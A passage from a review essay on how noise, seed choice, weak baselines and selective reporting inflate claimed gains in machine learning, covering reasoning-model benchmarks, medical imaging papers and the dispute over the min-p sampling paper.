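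To apply the test, researchers train methods A and B many times, in pairs that use the same data split, and count how often A wins. They conclude that A is better if the confidence interval for its win rate lies entirely above 50%, which guards against luck, and also extends above 75%, which guards against differences too small to matter. If A wins 16 of 20 pairs, the 95% interval is about 60% to 95%, and A passes. If A wins 120 of 200, the interval is 53% to 67%, so A probably has a real advantage, but it is too small to count. If both methods' scores follow bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, A wins 75% of the time when its average score is about 0.95σ higher.

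In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing one run of each method gave a false win about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of worthwhile improvements. With 50 runs of each, the test reduced these rates to about 5% and 30%. The 75% threshold is a convention, and Bouthillier and colleagues say each research community should set its own.

### Ten thousand seeds

In *torch.manual_seed(3407) is all you need*, Picard (2021) trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 with 10,000 different seeds. The average accuracy was 90.02%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. The best seed reached 90.83%, which is 0.81 points above the average, and the worst reached 89.01%.

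Researchers don't try 10,000 seeds on purpose, but a much smaller search is enough to create an apparent improvement. With this standard deviation, the best of 40 runs is on average half a point above the mean. Picard points out that researchers can run such a search without knowing it, because each time they make a harmless change and retrain, they draw another random result. Competition between teams and peer review then add further selection.

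Picard also trained three larger networks on ImageNet, with 50 seeds each. The gap between the best and worst seeds was about 0.4 to 0.5 points, which Picard says can be enough to get a paper into a selective conference. These figures probably understate the variation, because each network started from pretrained weights. But the CIFAR-10 network was well below the state of the art, and Picard expects better networks to vary less.

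### Smaller gains in mathematical reasoning

Developers now use reinforcement learning to improve language models' reasoning. The model writes several solutions to a problem, a program checks the final answers, and training makes successful solutions more likely. Many researchers measure progress on AIME, an American mathematics competition. Each year's set has only 30 questions, so each question is worth 3.3 percentage points. Language models also generate text partly at random, so the same trained model can score differently on repeated tests.

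*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) retested published models under uniform conditions and averaged each model's scores over ten attempts at each AIME. The table covers several models that different teams had trained from the same small DeepSeek model. That starting model scored 28.7% on the 2024 questions and 22.3% on the 2025 questions.

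| Trained model | Gain on AIME 2024 (points) | Gain on AIME 2025 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS1 | 0.2 | −1.0 |
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 | 0.4 |
| Open-RS3 | 1.0 | 2.4 |
| II-Thought | 3.3 | 1.7 |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 | 1.7 |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 | 8.0 |

Open-RS had reported gains of 10 to 15 points on AIME and two other benchmarks, but these essentially vanished. The gains of STILL-3 and FastCuRL shrank on the newer questions, while DeepScaleR's held. Choosing configurations by their AIME 2024 scores or training on similar questions would produce this pattern.

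Hochlehnert and colleagues conclude that only DeepScaleR improved robustly, which may be slightly harsh on FastCuRL. Scores on individual attempts at AIME had standard deviations of about 4 or 5 points, but an average of ten attempts varies only about a third as much. FastCuRL's 4.7-point gain on the 2025 questions is therefore 2.3 standard errors, which would usually count as significant. However, this calculation covers only randomness in the answers. It leaves out the luck of which 30 questions the test contains and the effect of the training seed, because each of these models was trained only once.

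Reinforcement learning worked better on models that had not yet learned to reason at length. A method called LIMR raised the score of the 7-billion-weight Qwen2.5-Math by 10 points on AIME 2024 and by 12 on MATH500, a benchmark with 500 questions, but lowered it by 0.9 on AIME 2025. Open Reasoner Zero, which started from a general Qwen model, beat Qwen's own instruction-trained version on five of six benchmarks, including both years of AIME.

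### Baselines that scored too low

Some gains shrank because researchers had underestimated how well the model performed before training. In 2025 Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the baseline scores in seven popular papers with official or standardized scores for the same models. In most of the papers the baselines were much too low, and in several cases the trained model scored worse than the original model did when measured correctly. Possible causes included unsuitable prompts, short limits on answer length, and software that failed to recognise correct answers in an unexpected format.

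One of the seven, *Spurious Rewards*, reported that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH500 after training with random rewards. The paper put the starting score at about 49%, but Hochlehnert and colleagues measured it at 64.3%. If the paper's score after training was right, the gain was only about 6 points.

A reader of the forum version, *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, objected that better testing might also raise the score after training, so the gain might remain. Chandak and colleagues agreed that the models should be tested the same way before and after training, but said that to their knowledge the trained models had not been released. Their comparison therefore shows that the gains are uncertain, but not how large they really are.

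In one of the papers, *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) raised a smaller Qwen model's MATH500 score from 36.0% to 73.6% by training it on a single problem. One version of the abstract gives only those scores, but the version in the conference proceedings adds a correction that only 8.6 of the 37.6 points gained go beyond fixing the format of answers. The other 29 points are a real improvement in the score, but not evidence of better reasoning.

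These surprising results may also depend on the model. *Spurious Rewards* itself reported that rewards that worked for Qwen often failed for other model families. *Mirage or Method?* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examines why reinforcement learning leads to such different conclusions.

A programming error can also make a baseline score too low. *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning* (2026) retested five methods that combine imitation of worked solutions with reinforcement learning in a single stage. The usual approach, which does imitation first and reinforcement learning second, had looked worse largely because of a bug in DeepSpeed, a popular training library, that silently skipped part of the data at each step. Fixing the bug closed most of the gap, and the properly trained baseline then beat all five methods on the kind of mathematics they had trained for.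 More seeds would not have exposed the bug, because it affected every baseline run. The retest covered only mathematics and two models, and it did not settle whether the newer methods could further improve a model after correct imitation training.

### Gains that held in 2026

Several 2026 papers repeated the training itself, usually with three seeds. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares Cue-GRPO with GRPO, a standard algorithm for training reasoning models. On AIME questions, Cue-GRPO's accuracy on a single attempt was higher than GRPO's with one seed and lower with the other two. But when the models had 256 attempts at each question and needed only one correct answer, Cue-GRPO led with every seed, by 3.4, 4.4 and 2.3 points. The main experiment used the seed with the 4.4-point lead, so it overstated the average gain by about a point.

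*AdaC-GRPO* (2026), on visual Sudoku puzzles, also based its main results on the best of three seeds, but the choice hardly mattered. The three seeds scored 21.9%, 20.7% and 21.1% on one group of puzzles, while the reported gain over a rival method was 17.6 points. The researchers did not repeat the rival method's run, but only an extraordinarily unlucky run would explain a gap that large.

In *DAGent* (2026), which trains agents to plan research tasks, the new training method beat GRPO with each of three seeds on all three benchmarks. Three wins out of three are weak evidence by themselves, because a method with no advantage would win all three one time in eight. It matters more how large the gain is compared with the variation between seeds. *DyJR* (2026) reports that its method beat two rivals by 1.5 and 2.3 points, with three runs each, and cautions that three runs give only a limited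 estimate of how much training varies.

Averaging over several benchmarks reduces the variation between runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three runs of GRPO scored 26.5%, 24.2% and 24.6% on AIME 2024, a range of 2.3 points. Their averages over six mathematics benchmarks were 50.2%, 50.2% and 49.5%, a range of 0.7 points.

### Settings and seeds in 160,000 runs

Researchers with a limited budget must choose between trying more configurations and repeating the same ones with more seeds. Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) compared the two in *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, using almost a million hours of processor time. They trained ten algorithms on 114 fixed datasets of recorded behaviour, with about 200 configurations for most combinations of algorithm and dataset.

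Scores varied more between settings than between seeds in 92% of 731 combinations, or 83% after outliers were removed. Among the best quarter of configurations, however, scores varied about as much between seeds as between settings. It therefore makes sense to search widely first, then repeat the best configurations with new seeds. Omi and colleagues suggest 25 to 50 configurations as a compromise. On tasks with continuous movements, such as robot control, that was enough to find good scores, but more configurations were needed before the ranking of the algorithms settled.

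Tuning also changed which algorithm won. With settings based on the original papers, the algorithm BCQ ranked above another, IQL, across 49 datasets, but tuning reversed the order. The winner also depended on the choice of datasets. In random selections of 10 to 15 continuous-control datasets, as many as some well-known papers have used, the winner differed from the winner on the full set 21% to 25% of the time.

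These agents learned from recordings, so their actions did not affect their training data. Seeds probably matter more, relative to settings, when agents explore for themselves.

### How many seeds a gain needs

Detecting a true gain of Δ nine times in ten takes 2 × (3.24 × σ / Δ)² runs per method, according to the formula from the beginning. The table shows how many runs that means for some of the scatter measured above.

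| What varies | σ (points) | Gain to detect (points) | Runs per method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picard's CIFAR-10 network, retrained | 0.23 | 0.5 | 5 |
| GRPO retrained, average of six mathematics benchmarks | 0.4 | 1 | 4 |
| GRPO retrained, AIME 2024 only | 1.2 | 1 | 31 |
| One trained DeepSeek model, retaking AIME 2024 | 4.8 | 3 | 54 |

Detecting a gain half as large takes four times as many runs. The two GRPO rows are rough because they use a σ estimated from only three runs, and the smallest numbers in the table should be a little higher for the same reason. The formula also assumes roughly a bell curve, but Tanaka and Mahmood found that only about 32% of their sets of runs were consistent with one. Many more runs are needed when some fail completely. For example, showing that a new method lowers the failure rate from 30% to 20% would take roughly 390 runs of each method.

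Few teams have the computing time for this many runs. Agarwal and colleagues note that even five runs on the full set of more than 50 Atari games take over 1,000 days of processor time, and a company that spends months training one large language model will not train it 31 times to get better statistics. A conference can ask for error bars, but the runs would still take as much computing time.

Researchers can reduce some of the uncertainty without new training, however, by having a model retake a test 54 times or by adding more questions. Bouthillier and colleagues also found a faster way to repeat training. Tuning once and then randomising everything else took 21 hours for 100 measurements, compared with 1,070 hours when they repeated the tuning each time. The faster method was less accurate, but usually much better than varying only the starting weights. Researchers can also measure the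 scatter on smaller models, though the comparisons of Muon and AdamW show that an advantage can change with model size.

A company needs more training seeds if it credits an improvement to a new training method, but not if it only wants to know whether its finished model beats another. By the same formula, a comparison with one run of each method reliably detects only gains of at least 4.6σ. For GRPO, that is about 1.8 points on the average of six benchmarks and 5.5 points on AIME 2024 alone.

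## Claims of superiority in medical imaging

Even after a network is trained, its score depends on which examples happen to be in the test set. If a network classifies 90% of all possible images correctly, its accuracy has a standard deviation of 1.3 percentage points on 500 random images and 3.8 points on 62. This noise matters especially in medical imaging, where experts must label the scans and test sets are often small. The US Food and Drug Administration requires companies to include confidence intervals when they seek approval for AI devices, according to *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (André, Heitz and colleagues, 2026), but researchers publishing papers face no such rule.

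### What 347 papers reported

*False Promises in Medical Imaging AI?* (Christodoulou, Reinke and colleagues, 2025) examined papers from the 2023 meeting of MICCAI, a selective conference on medical image computing. It included every paper whose main task was classification, such as deciding whether a scan shows a tumour, or segmentation, such as outlining the tumour. The usual measure for segmentation is the Dice score, which is twice the area shared by the program's outline and the expert's, divided by the sum of the two areas. If each outline covers 100 pixels and they share 80, the score is 0.8. Two researchers independently extracted the data from each paper, and two others settled disagreements.

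| | Classification | Segmentation |
|---|---|---|
| Papers examined | 126 | 221 |
| Authors claimed to outperform earlier methods | over 80% | over 80% |
| Authors ran a significance test | 13% | 10% |
| Median lead over the second-ranked method | 0.01 (accuracy) | 0.01 (Dice) |
| Median test set | 500 images | 62 images |

Most papers printed their own method's score in bold as the best in the table, without showing how uncertain it was. Only five segmentation papers, and no classification papers, gave the standard deviation of scores on an independent test set. Even a confidence interval can mislead if the test set is too small. In experiments on 24 tasks, André and colleagues found that reliable intervals required from a few dozen to several thousand images, depending on the task, the performance measure and how the interval was calculated.

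### From a small lead to a probability

Suppose classifier A beats classifier B by 0.01 in accuracy on 500 images, which means A classified five more images correctly. Only the images that exactly one of them got right help to show which is better. If there are 51 of these, about 10% of the total, then A was right on 28 and B on 23. A fair coin tossed 51 times would often give a split at least that uneven.

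To turn this into a probability, give each image +1 if only A is right, −1 if only B is right, and 0 otherwise. The average is A's lead, 0.01, and its standard error is

√((0.10 − 0.01²) / 500) ≈ 0.014

The lead is therefore only 0.7 standard errors. With a flat prior, which treats every possible difference between A and B as equally plausible before the test, the chance that A is really no better than B is about 24%. The table shows how this chance falls as the number of test cases grows, if the lead and the rate of disagreement stay the same.

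| Test images | Standard error | Chance that A is no better |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.014 | 24% |
| 1,000 | 0.010 | 16% |
| 2,000 | 0.007 | 8% |
| 4,000 | 0.005 | 2% |

Christodoulou and colleagues made a similar calculation for the two top-ranked methods, A and B, in each paper. For classification, they started from a flat prior over the four outcomes for an image (both right, only A right, only B right, both wrong) and updated it with the paper's results. They then drew many possible pairs of true accuracies and counted how often B was at least as good as A.

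The segmentation analysis compares the methods' average Dice scores. The standard error of the difference between two methods is √((s_A² + s_B² − 2r s_A s_B) / n), where s_A and s_B are the standard deviations of their scores across n images, and r is the correlation between those scores. If both methods find the same scans difficult, r is high and much of the noise cancels out in the difference. With 62 images, a lead of 0.01 and standard deviations of 0.15, the chance that the higher-scoring method is actually no better is about 36% if r is 0 and 26% if r is 0.67.

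The chance that the top-ranked method was no better than the runner-up could be calculated for only 43 classification papers and 131 segmentation papers. The others had no separate test set, did not report its size, or did not report accuracy or Dice scores for at least two methods. The chance exceeded 5% in 86% of the classification papers and 53% of the segmentation papers, and exceeded 30% in 58% and 25% respectively. The figures are lower for segmentation, despite its smaller test sets, because a Dice score summarises many pixels and so carries more information than a single right or wrong answer.

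The 86% includes papers whose rankings are probably right, such as one with a 6% chance of a wrong ranking, so it is not the share of claims that are false. The two thresholds allow a rough calculation of how many rankings are wrong. Since the chance of a wrong ranking can't exceed 50% when the prior is flat and A scored higher, the expected share of wrong rankings is between 19% and 38% for classification and between 9% and 23% for segmentation. Most of the rankings would therefore be right, if the estimates are sound.

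### Congruence borrowed from other data

The calculation depends on how similarly the two methods behave, which Christodoulou and colleagues call model congruence. For classification, it is the share of images that both methods get right. For segmentation, it is the correlation r. Authors rarely report either, so Christodoulou and colleagues estimated them from other data. They ran five network designs on 12 medical classification tasks and used the results of 19 methods from a segmentation competition with ten tasks. The median congruence was 0.67 for both kinds of task. They also estimated missing standard deviations for segmentation, using a curve from their 2024 study, *Confidence Intervals Uncovered*, that relates the standard deviation to the average Dice score.

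The borrowed value of 0.67 is sometimes impossible. If two classifiers are right on 90% and 89% of the images, they must both be right on at least 79%, because 0.90 + 0.89 − 1 = 0.79. In such cases, Christodoulou and colleagues used the nearest possible value, here 0.79. This assumes that the two classifiers never fail on the same image, which is unlikely because some scans are hard for any program. Under this assumption, the classifiers would disagree on 21% of the images, and with 500 images the chance of a wrong ranking would be about 31%. If they both failed on 5% of the images, they would disagree on only 11%, and the chance would be about 25%.

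The estimate is therefore probably too high for accurate classifiers, so some papers may be on the wrong side of the 30% line. For classifiers below 67% accuracy, the error goes the other way, because the adjustment assumes that the better one is right wherever the worse one is. Christodoulou and colleagues repeated the analysis with lower and higher congruence values (0.47 and 0.83) and reached the same overall conclusion. But this check can't reveal the problem when two classifiers average more than about 92% accuracy, because all three values are then impossible and the adjustment replaces them with the same number.

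The researchers who ran the original experiments don't need to guess, because they know how each method did on each image. The German Cancer Research Center (DKFZ) now offers the calculation online as *Claims Reloaded*, where researchers can upload their results for individual images. Reviewers, who usually don't have those results, can enter summary figures instead. In its *Reviewer Guidelines* for 2026, MICCAI asks reviewers to consider whether authors reported uncertainty and carried out a proper statistical analysis.

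### Errors outside the estimate

The estimate accounts only for chance in which images are in the test set. Most other likely errors make a false claim more probable than estimated.

The estimate does not correct for the upward bias from choosing configurations by their test scores. *Conditioning noise is a free regularizer for LoRA fine-tuning* (2026), a paper on detecting flaws in microscope slides, measured one form of this bias. Setting decision thresholds on the same slides used for the final score raised F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, by 0.016. This was more than the 0.007 to 0.013 gained from the paper's method.

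Leakage, in which information about the test data gets into training, also inflates scores. If it helps the new method more than the baseline, the estimate of how often claims of superiority are false is too low. If it helps both equally, both scores are too high, but the ranking may still be correct.

Another error is to count several images of one patient as independent evidence. *A Leakage-Aware Comparative Benchmark of Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and Transformer Models* (2026), a paper on detecting leukaemia, warns that this understates the uncertainty. Suppose the 500 images in the worked case came from 50 patients, ten from each, and A's advantage over B had a correlation of 0.3 between images of the same patient. The 500 images would then carry as much information as about 135 independent ones (500 / (1 + 9 × 0.3)), and the chance that A is no better would rise from 24% to about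 36%.

Unequal tuning is a different problem, because a larger test set would only make the wrong conclusion look more certain. *nnU-Net Revisited* (Isensee, Wald and colleagues, 2024) retested newer segmentation methods against nnU-Net, a program from 2018 that automatically configures a standard network for each dataset. On five of six datasets, the original nnU-Net beat all four transformer-based methods tested. The reported advantage of another method, U-Mamba, came from a better underlying network and not from its new "Mamba" layers. One version scored 86.2 on kidney scans and 83.5 on abdominal scans with those layers, and 86.0 and 83.7 without them.

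Isensee had created nnU-Net, and the team ran most competing methods inside its software, often with default settings, so the comparison may have favoured nnU-Net. MedNeXt, a newer method, still beat the original nnU-Net on all six datasets, though its faster version took more than seven times as long to train.

Training seeds add further uncertainty to claims that one method is better than another. Sanchez, Macias Gordaliza and Bach Cuadra (2025), in *Accounting for Underspecification in Statistical Claims of Model Superiority*, reproduced the original estimate and added a standard deviation of 0.01 between seeds for each method. The standard error of the difference then can't fall below √(0.01² + 0.01²), or 0.014, however many images the test set contains. A lead of 0.01 would therefore leave at least a 24% chance that the winner was no better. Sanchez and colleagues conclude that researchers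 would need leads of more than 0.03 to be confident. This requirement may be too strict, because the 0.01 figure comes from experiments with at most 188 test images, and they expect seeds to matter less with larger test sets.

### Cross-validation instead of more scans

Christodoulou and colleagues calculate that confirming a lead of 0.01 would take a test set at least eight times the median size for classification and ten times for segmentation. Labelling that many more scans is often too expensive, but cross-validation gets more information from the existing ones. Researchers randomly split their data into a training part and a test part, train the network on the first and score it on the second. They then repeat this with new random splits and average the scores.

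Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, measured how much it helps to repeat the split into training and test images. They used PatchCamelyon, a collection of small images of lymph-node tissue, some of which contain cancer. To imitate small studies, they drew 500 images at a time, using 400 for training and 100 for testing. They used about 245,000 other images to measure each network's true accuracy almost exactly. With 20 splits, the noise from the choice of test images was as low as with a single test set about 8 to 11 times larger, depending on the network. These figures are uncertain, and for the network with the largest benefit the 95% interval runs from 8 to 17.

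Testing on 20 splits can be worth more than five test sets, even though the whole study contained only five times as many images as one test set. This is because networks trained on different splits make partly different mistakes, so testing an image again adds some information. For K splits, the benefit is roughly K / (1 + (K − 1)ω), where ω measures how much the splits repeat one another's errors. With 20 splits, an ω of 0.2 gives a benefit of about 4, and an ω of 0.05 gives about 10. Researchers can estimate ω after three splits and stop if more would add little. Retraining on one fixed split with new seeds is less useful, because the result still depends on which images happen to be in the test set.

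Cross-validation also made rankings more reliable. In studies with 240 training images, one network had a true lead of 0.009 over another. A single split ranked them correctly in 46% of 50 repeated studies, no better than chance, compared with 82% for 20 splits. For two networks with a true gap of 0.034, the share of correct rankings rose from 72% with a single split to 100% with 20.

Eve and colleagues found that cross-validation picked the better of two networks much more often than a significance test within one cross-validation run detected the difference between them. Using more splits did not help the test. The splits share images, so researchers can't treat the scores from 20 splits as 20 independent results.

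Twenty splits also require training each method 20 times, which is practical for small networks but often not for large ones. The results show how well a training method works on average, not how well the particular network a hospital plans to install will perform. Researchers must also choose settings using only the training part of each split to avoid reintroducing the selection effect.

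## The min-p sampling paper and the attempts to correct it

Christodoulou and colleagues had to judge most papers from summary figures. The inventors of min-p sampling, however, posted the individual ratings from their human study online, so critics could recalculate the results. The inventors replied and revised their paper.

### How min-p chooses a word

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and a procedure called a sampler draws one at random according to those probabilities. At temperature T, the sampler first raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so that they add up to 100%. A temperature above 1 therefore makes unlikely tokens more likely to be drawn.

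*Turning Up the Heat* (Nguyen, Baker and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a sentence about rainbows that breaks off after "dispersion of". The model gives "light" a probability of 98.3% and "sunlight" 1.3%. At temperature 3 these become 34.4% and 8.1%, "water" gets 3.4%, and the rest is spread over many other tokens, most of them poor choices. Basic sampling draws from all of these tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the most likely tokens until their probabilities add up to a chosen total, often 90%, which in this example still includes "moisture".

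Min-p keeps only tokens whose probability is at least a chosen fraction of the top token's. In the example, the top token, "light", has a probability of 34.4%, so a fraction of 0.1 puts the cut-off at 3.44%. Only "light" and "sunlight" remain, and their probabilities are rescaled to 81% and 19%. If the top token had a probability of only 12%, the cut-off would fall to 1.2% and more tokens would pass.

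Nguyen and colleagues claimed that min-p produces better and more varied text than other samplers, especially at high temperatures. Their paper was the 18th highest-scoring submission to ICLR 2025, which selected it for an oral presentation. They offered four kinds of evidence: human ratings, benchmark scores, judgments by a language model, and figures on how widely programmers had adopted min-p. *Min-p, Max Exaggeration* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch, 2025) re-examined all four.

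### The human ratings

In the human study, 54 people read sets of three short stories and rated each set's quality and diversity from 1 to 10. The stories were generated at three temperatures, with two groups of sampler settings called low and high diversity. Nguyen and colleagues reported that min-p "consistently" scored higher than top-p in all settings.

Schaeffer and colleagues found in the published data that participants had also rated basic sampling. Those scores, a third of the total, were missing from the min-p paper, and Nguyen and colleagues later added them to the results table. Basic sampling had a higher average than min-p on four of six ratings in the low-diversity group, while min-p came first on all six in the high-diversity group.

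The original significance test pooled all the settings, so it tested only whether min-p beat top-p on average. Most of min-p's average lead came from the low-diversity group, where top-p kept only the top 10% of the probability, often a single token. In the revised table, min-p led top-p by an average of 3.2 points in that group and 0.4 in the high-diversity group. According to Schaeffer and colleagues, the min-p researchers publicly called the low-diversity settings "quite experimental" and told Schaeffer's group to focus on the high-diversity ones.

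Schaeffer and colleagues therefore tested each high-diversity setting separately. The table gives the p-value for each, which is the probability that min-p would lead by at least as much as it did if it were no better.

| Min-p compared with | Temperature 1 | Temperature 2 | Temperature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic, quality | 0.370 | 0.260 | 0.001 |
| Top-p, quality | 0.023 | 0.121 | 0.025 |
| Basic, diversity | 0.378 | 0.034 | 0.201 |
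| Top-p, diversity | 0.006 | 0.078 | 0.195 |

Five of the 12 p-values are below the usual threshold of 0.05. But every extra test makes a false win more likely, and 12 independent tests of a sampler with no advantage would have a 46% chance of producing at least one. The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which keeps the chance of any false win at 5% or less, even if the tests are related. This lowers the threshold to 0.05/12, or 0.0042, and only min-p's lead over basic sampling in quality at temperature 3 passes. At the 1% level, the threshold is 0.0008 and no result passes.

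The correction is strict, and failing it does not show that two samplers are equal. If min-p had no real advantage, an average of 0.6 of the 12 tests would give a p-value below 0.05. Five did, which suggests that min-p's stories were slightly better in some settings. The original claim can be rejected even without the correction, because claiming a lead in every setting requires all 12 tests to pass, and seven fail at the ordinary 0.05 threshold.

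In all these tests, everyone read the same three stories for each setting, so one setting could have come out ahead just because a few of its stories happened to turn out well. Adding more participants would not fix this weakness.

Nguyen and colleagues also wrote that participants "frequently noted" that stories generated with min-p were more coherent and creative. Schaeffer and colleagues sorted the participants' written comments by hand and found that more people preferred basic sampling than min-p. A later revision of the original paper describes the comments only as varied.

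### Benchmarks, an AI judge and GitHub stars

Nguyen and colleagues reported that at temperature 1.5, the model Mistral 7B solved 18.4% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K with min-p and 0.7% with top-p. Both samplers did far better at low temperatures. With the settings most people use, the best scores in the paper's tables are 40.3% for min-p and 40.0% for top-p.

Schaeffer and colleagues ran a much larger comparison on GSM8K, with nine models, 31 temperatures from 0 to 3, and three seeds. They tested basic sampling, top-p, min-p and top-k, which keeps a fixed number of tokens. They tried six values of each sampler's own parameter, except for basic sampling, which has only temperature. To give every sampler the same amount of tuning, they drew an equal number of configurations at random for each, from one to 100, and recorded the best score. They repeated each draw 150 times and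 averaged the results. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the others.

The original authors replied that the critics had used a prompt format meant only for Llama models. The critics had copied the command from the authors' public notebook, but they reran the experiment with the standard format. The results were nearly identical, except that min-p did better on 2 of 12 model versions. This is good evidence that min-p doesn't raise the best achievable accuracy on GSM8K. The experiment didn't test whether min-p makes stories more varied, or how it compares with other sampling methods at a fixed high temperature.

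For the third line of evidence, GPT-4 Turbo compared creative writing from each sampler with writing from basic sampling at temperature 1. Nguyen and colleagues reported that, at the same temperature, min-p won 52.0% of these comparisons and top-p won 50.1%. Schaeffer and colleagues found that they had reported the higher of two available scores for min-p but the lower of two for top-p. The revised paper gives top-p's higher score, 50.4%, but the change hardly matters because each figure has a 95% margin of error of about 3.7 points.

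Min-p's best result, 56.5% at temperature 1.5, lies outside that margin. But it is the highest of 39 results in the full table, and Schaeffer and colleagues estimate that min-p got about twice as much tuning as top-p and ten times as much as basic sampling. A second run in the same table, with the same settings and a different seed, won only 52.9%, the kind of drop that selecting the highest result would produce.

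The fourth line of evidence was a claim that more than 54,000 repositories (software projects) on the website GitHub used min-p, and that these had 1.1 million "stars" (user bookmarks) in total. Schaeffer and colleagues added up the stars of eight leading language-model projects and got only 453,000. Nguyen and colleagues explained that they had searched GitHub for terms such as "min_p", which produced many false matches, and they withdrew both numbers. They now cite the popularity of software libraries that include min-p as an option. Schaeffer and colleagues compare this to "publishing a book and then claiming credit for the library". Even an accurate count would have shown only that programmers wanted to try min-p.

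### A second human study

In response to the criticism, Nguyen and colleagues ran a new human study. They said the software in the first study had removed unlikely tokens before applying the temperature, which weakened the effect of every sampler. In the rainbow example, min-p would then keep only "light", so the temperature would have no effect. The new software applied the temperature first. The researchers asked participants to read one complete story per setting and to penalise incoherence. The table gives quality and then diversity for one group of settings.

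| Temperature | Basic | Top-p (0.9) | Min-p (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.4, 6.7 | 6.7, 6.2 | 7.6, 7.0 |
| 2 | 1.0, 1.1 | 7.4, 7.0 | 7.5, 7.1 |
| 3 | 1.0, 1.1 | 1.2, 1.3 | 5.8, 5.9 |

At temperature 3, min-p still produced a readable story, while the other samplers produced nonsense. Nguyen and colleagues regard this as min-p's core advantage. Schaeffer and colleagues reply that min-p's story was worse at temperature 3 than at lower temperatures, so a user who wants the best text has no reason to choose that setting.

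Their reply depends partly on one disputed number. For a looser min-p setting of 0.05 at temperature 2, the paper reports a diversity score of 7.8, clearly the highest in the study. Schaeffer and colleagues calculated 5.8 from the published data, but a later revision of the paper still reports 7.8. If 7.8 is right, a higher temperature with min-p increased diversity with some loss of quality, whereas 5.8 would mean that it lowered both ratings. Even a correct score would be weak evidence about variety, because participants read only one story per setting and could not judge how much a sampler's stories differ from one another.

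The revision also acknowledges constructive discussions with Schaeffer and Kazdan, but still concludes that min-p "consistently outperforms existing methods in both quality and diversity". The evidence supports a narrower claim, that min-p stays coherent at temperatures where basic sampling and top-p at its usual settings break down. Nobody has shown that it produces better text than a well-chosen alternative at an ordinary temperature.

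### Errors and accusations

Anyone can check the data for three faults: the pooled test, the missing baseline and the unequal tuning. Schaeffer (2026), in *Why ML Conferences Have Lost Legitimacy*, goes further and calls the adoption numbers "fabricated" and the judge's scores "cherry-picked". Both words imply intent, which the evidence does not establish. A careless search would explain the GitHub numbers. The reported judge scores came from settings that Nguyen and colleagues describe as standard (0.05 for min-p and 0.9 for top-p). The critics found the missing ratings in data that Nguyen and colleagues had made public.

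Three of the four reviewers, and the senior reviewer who oversaw them, had praised min-p's wide adoption. Schaeffer complains that nobody reconsidered the decision to give the paper an oral presentation after the authors withdrew the GitHub numbers on adoption. When his team contacted the conference's chairs, the chairs suggested posting a comment on OpenReview, the website that hosts the reviews.

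### The claim in two later papers

Schaeffer traces the claim into *Artificial Hivemind*, which won a best-paper award at NeurIPS 2025. In it, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) found that language models give very similar answers to open-ended requests, such as one for a metaphor about time. They tested whether min-p would make the answers more varied, but 61.2% of response pairs still had a similarity above 0.8, where 1 means identical in meaning. In the original version, they concluded that "more generalizable solutions are needed at the model training level".

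Schaeffer argues that this conclusion rests entirely on the false premise that min-p increases diversity. The objection to the inference is sound, because one sampler's failure is weak evidence about other samplers or about prompts. However, the paper's main finding, that answers are similar, came from ordinary top-p sampling and so does not depend on min-p. Min-p may not have failed completely, either. With top-p at temperature 1, average similarity exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. If that percentage is comparable with the one for min-p, similarity fell somewhat under min-p, but min-p ran at temperature 2, and the higher temperature may have caused the drop.

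The revised paper has a milder conclusion. Jiang and colleagues now call sampling methods "an important part of the solution" and training "another crucial component". They also argue that users should not have to choose and configure a sampler themselves, a reason unrelated to min-p's performance.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, tested a different remedy that needs no training. They reworded the request for a metaphor in five ways, such as by telling the model it was a poet known for startling imagery. Across 15 models and 12 topics, the rewordings made responses more varied by several measures. With the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the responses they could classify fell from 48% to about 35%. The number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly, so this is modest evidence that rewording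 prompts can help.

The second paper Schaeffer criticises, *p-less Sampling* (Tan, Wu and Howard, 2025), was an oral presentation at ICLR 2026. It proposes a sampler whose only setting is temperature. Its cut-off is the sum of the squared probabilities of all tokens. For the rainbow sentence at temperature 3, that is about 13%, so only "light" would pass.

Schaeffer objects that the paper's main results compare p-less with other samplers left at their default settings. Averaged over temperatures from 0.5 to 2, a small Llama model solved 26.7% of GSM8K problems with p-less and 21.0% with top-p at 0.9. In a wider search of settings, which Tan and colleagues reported for only one of their three models, top-p at 0.4 reached 26.4%, so tuning removed about 95% of the gap. At temperature 1, differences between the samplers were small and sometimes favoured the older ones. Mistral 7B solved 57.6%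 of GSM8K problems by always taking the most likely token and 57.5% with p-less.

Schaeffer's charge that Tan and colleagues repeated the min-p paper's mistakes is partly unfair. P-less has nothing to tune except temperature, so a comparison with default settings answers a reasonable question for users who don't want to tune anything. Tan and colleagues also tested several samplers besides min-p, so the case for p-less doesn't depend on min-p being a strong rival. But their claim that p-less "consistently outperforms" existing samplers goes further than their own wider search supports.

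Tan and colleagues' results also confirm part of the min-p paper. At temperature 2, Mistral 7B solved 45.7% of GSM8K problems with min-p and 0.2% with top-p at 0.9. Tan and colleagues were promoting a competing method, so they had no reason to favor min-p.

### A track for refutations

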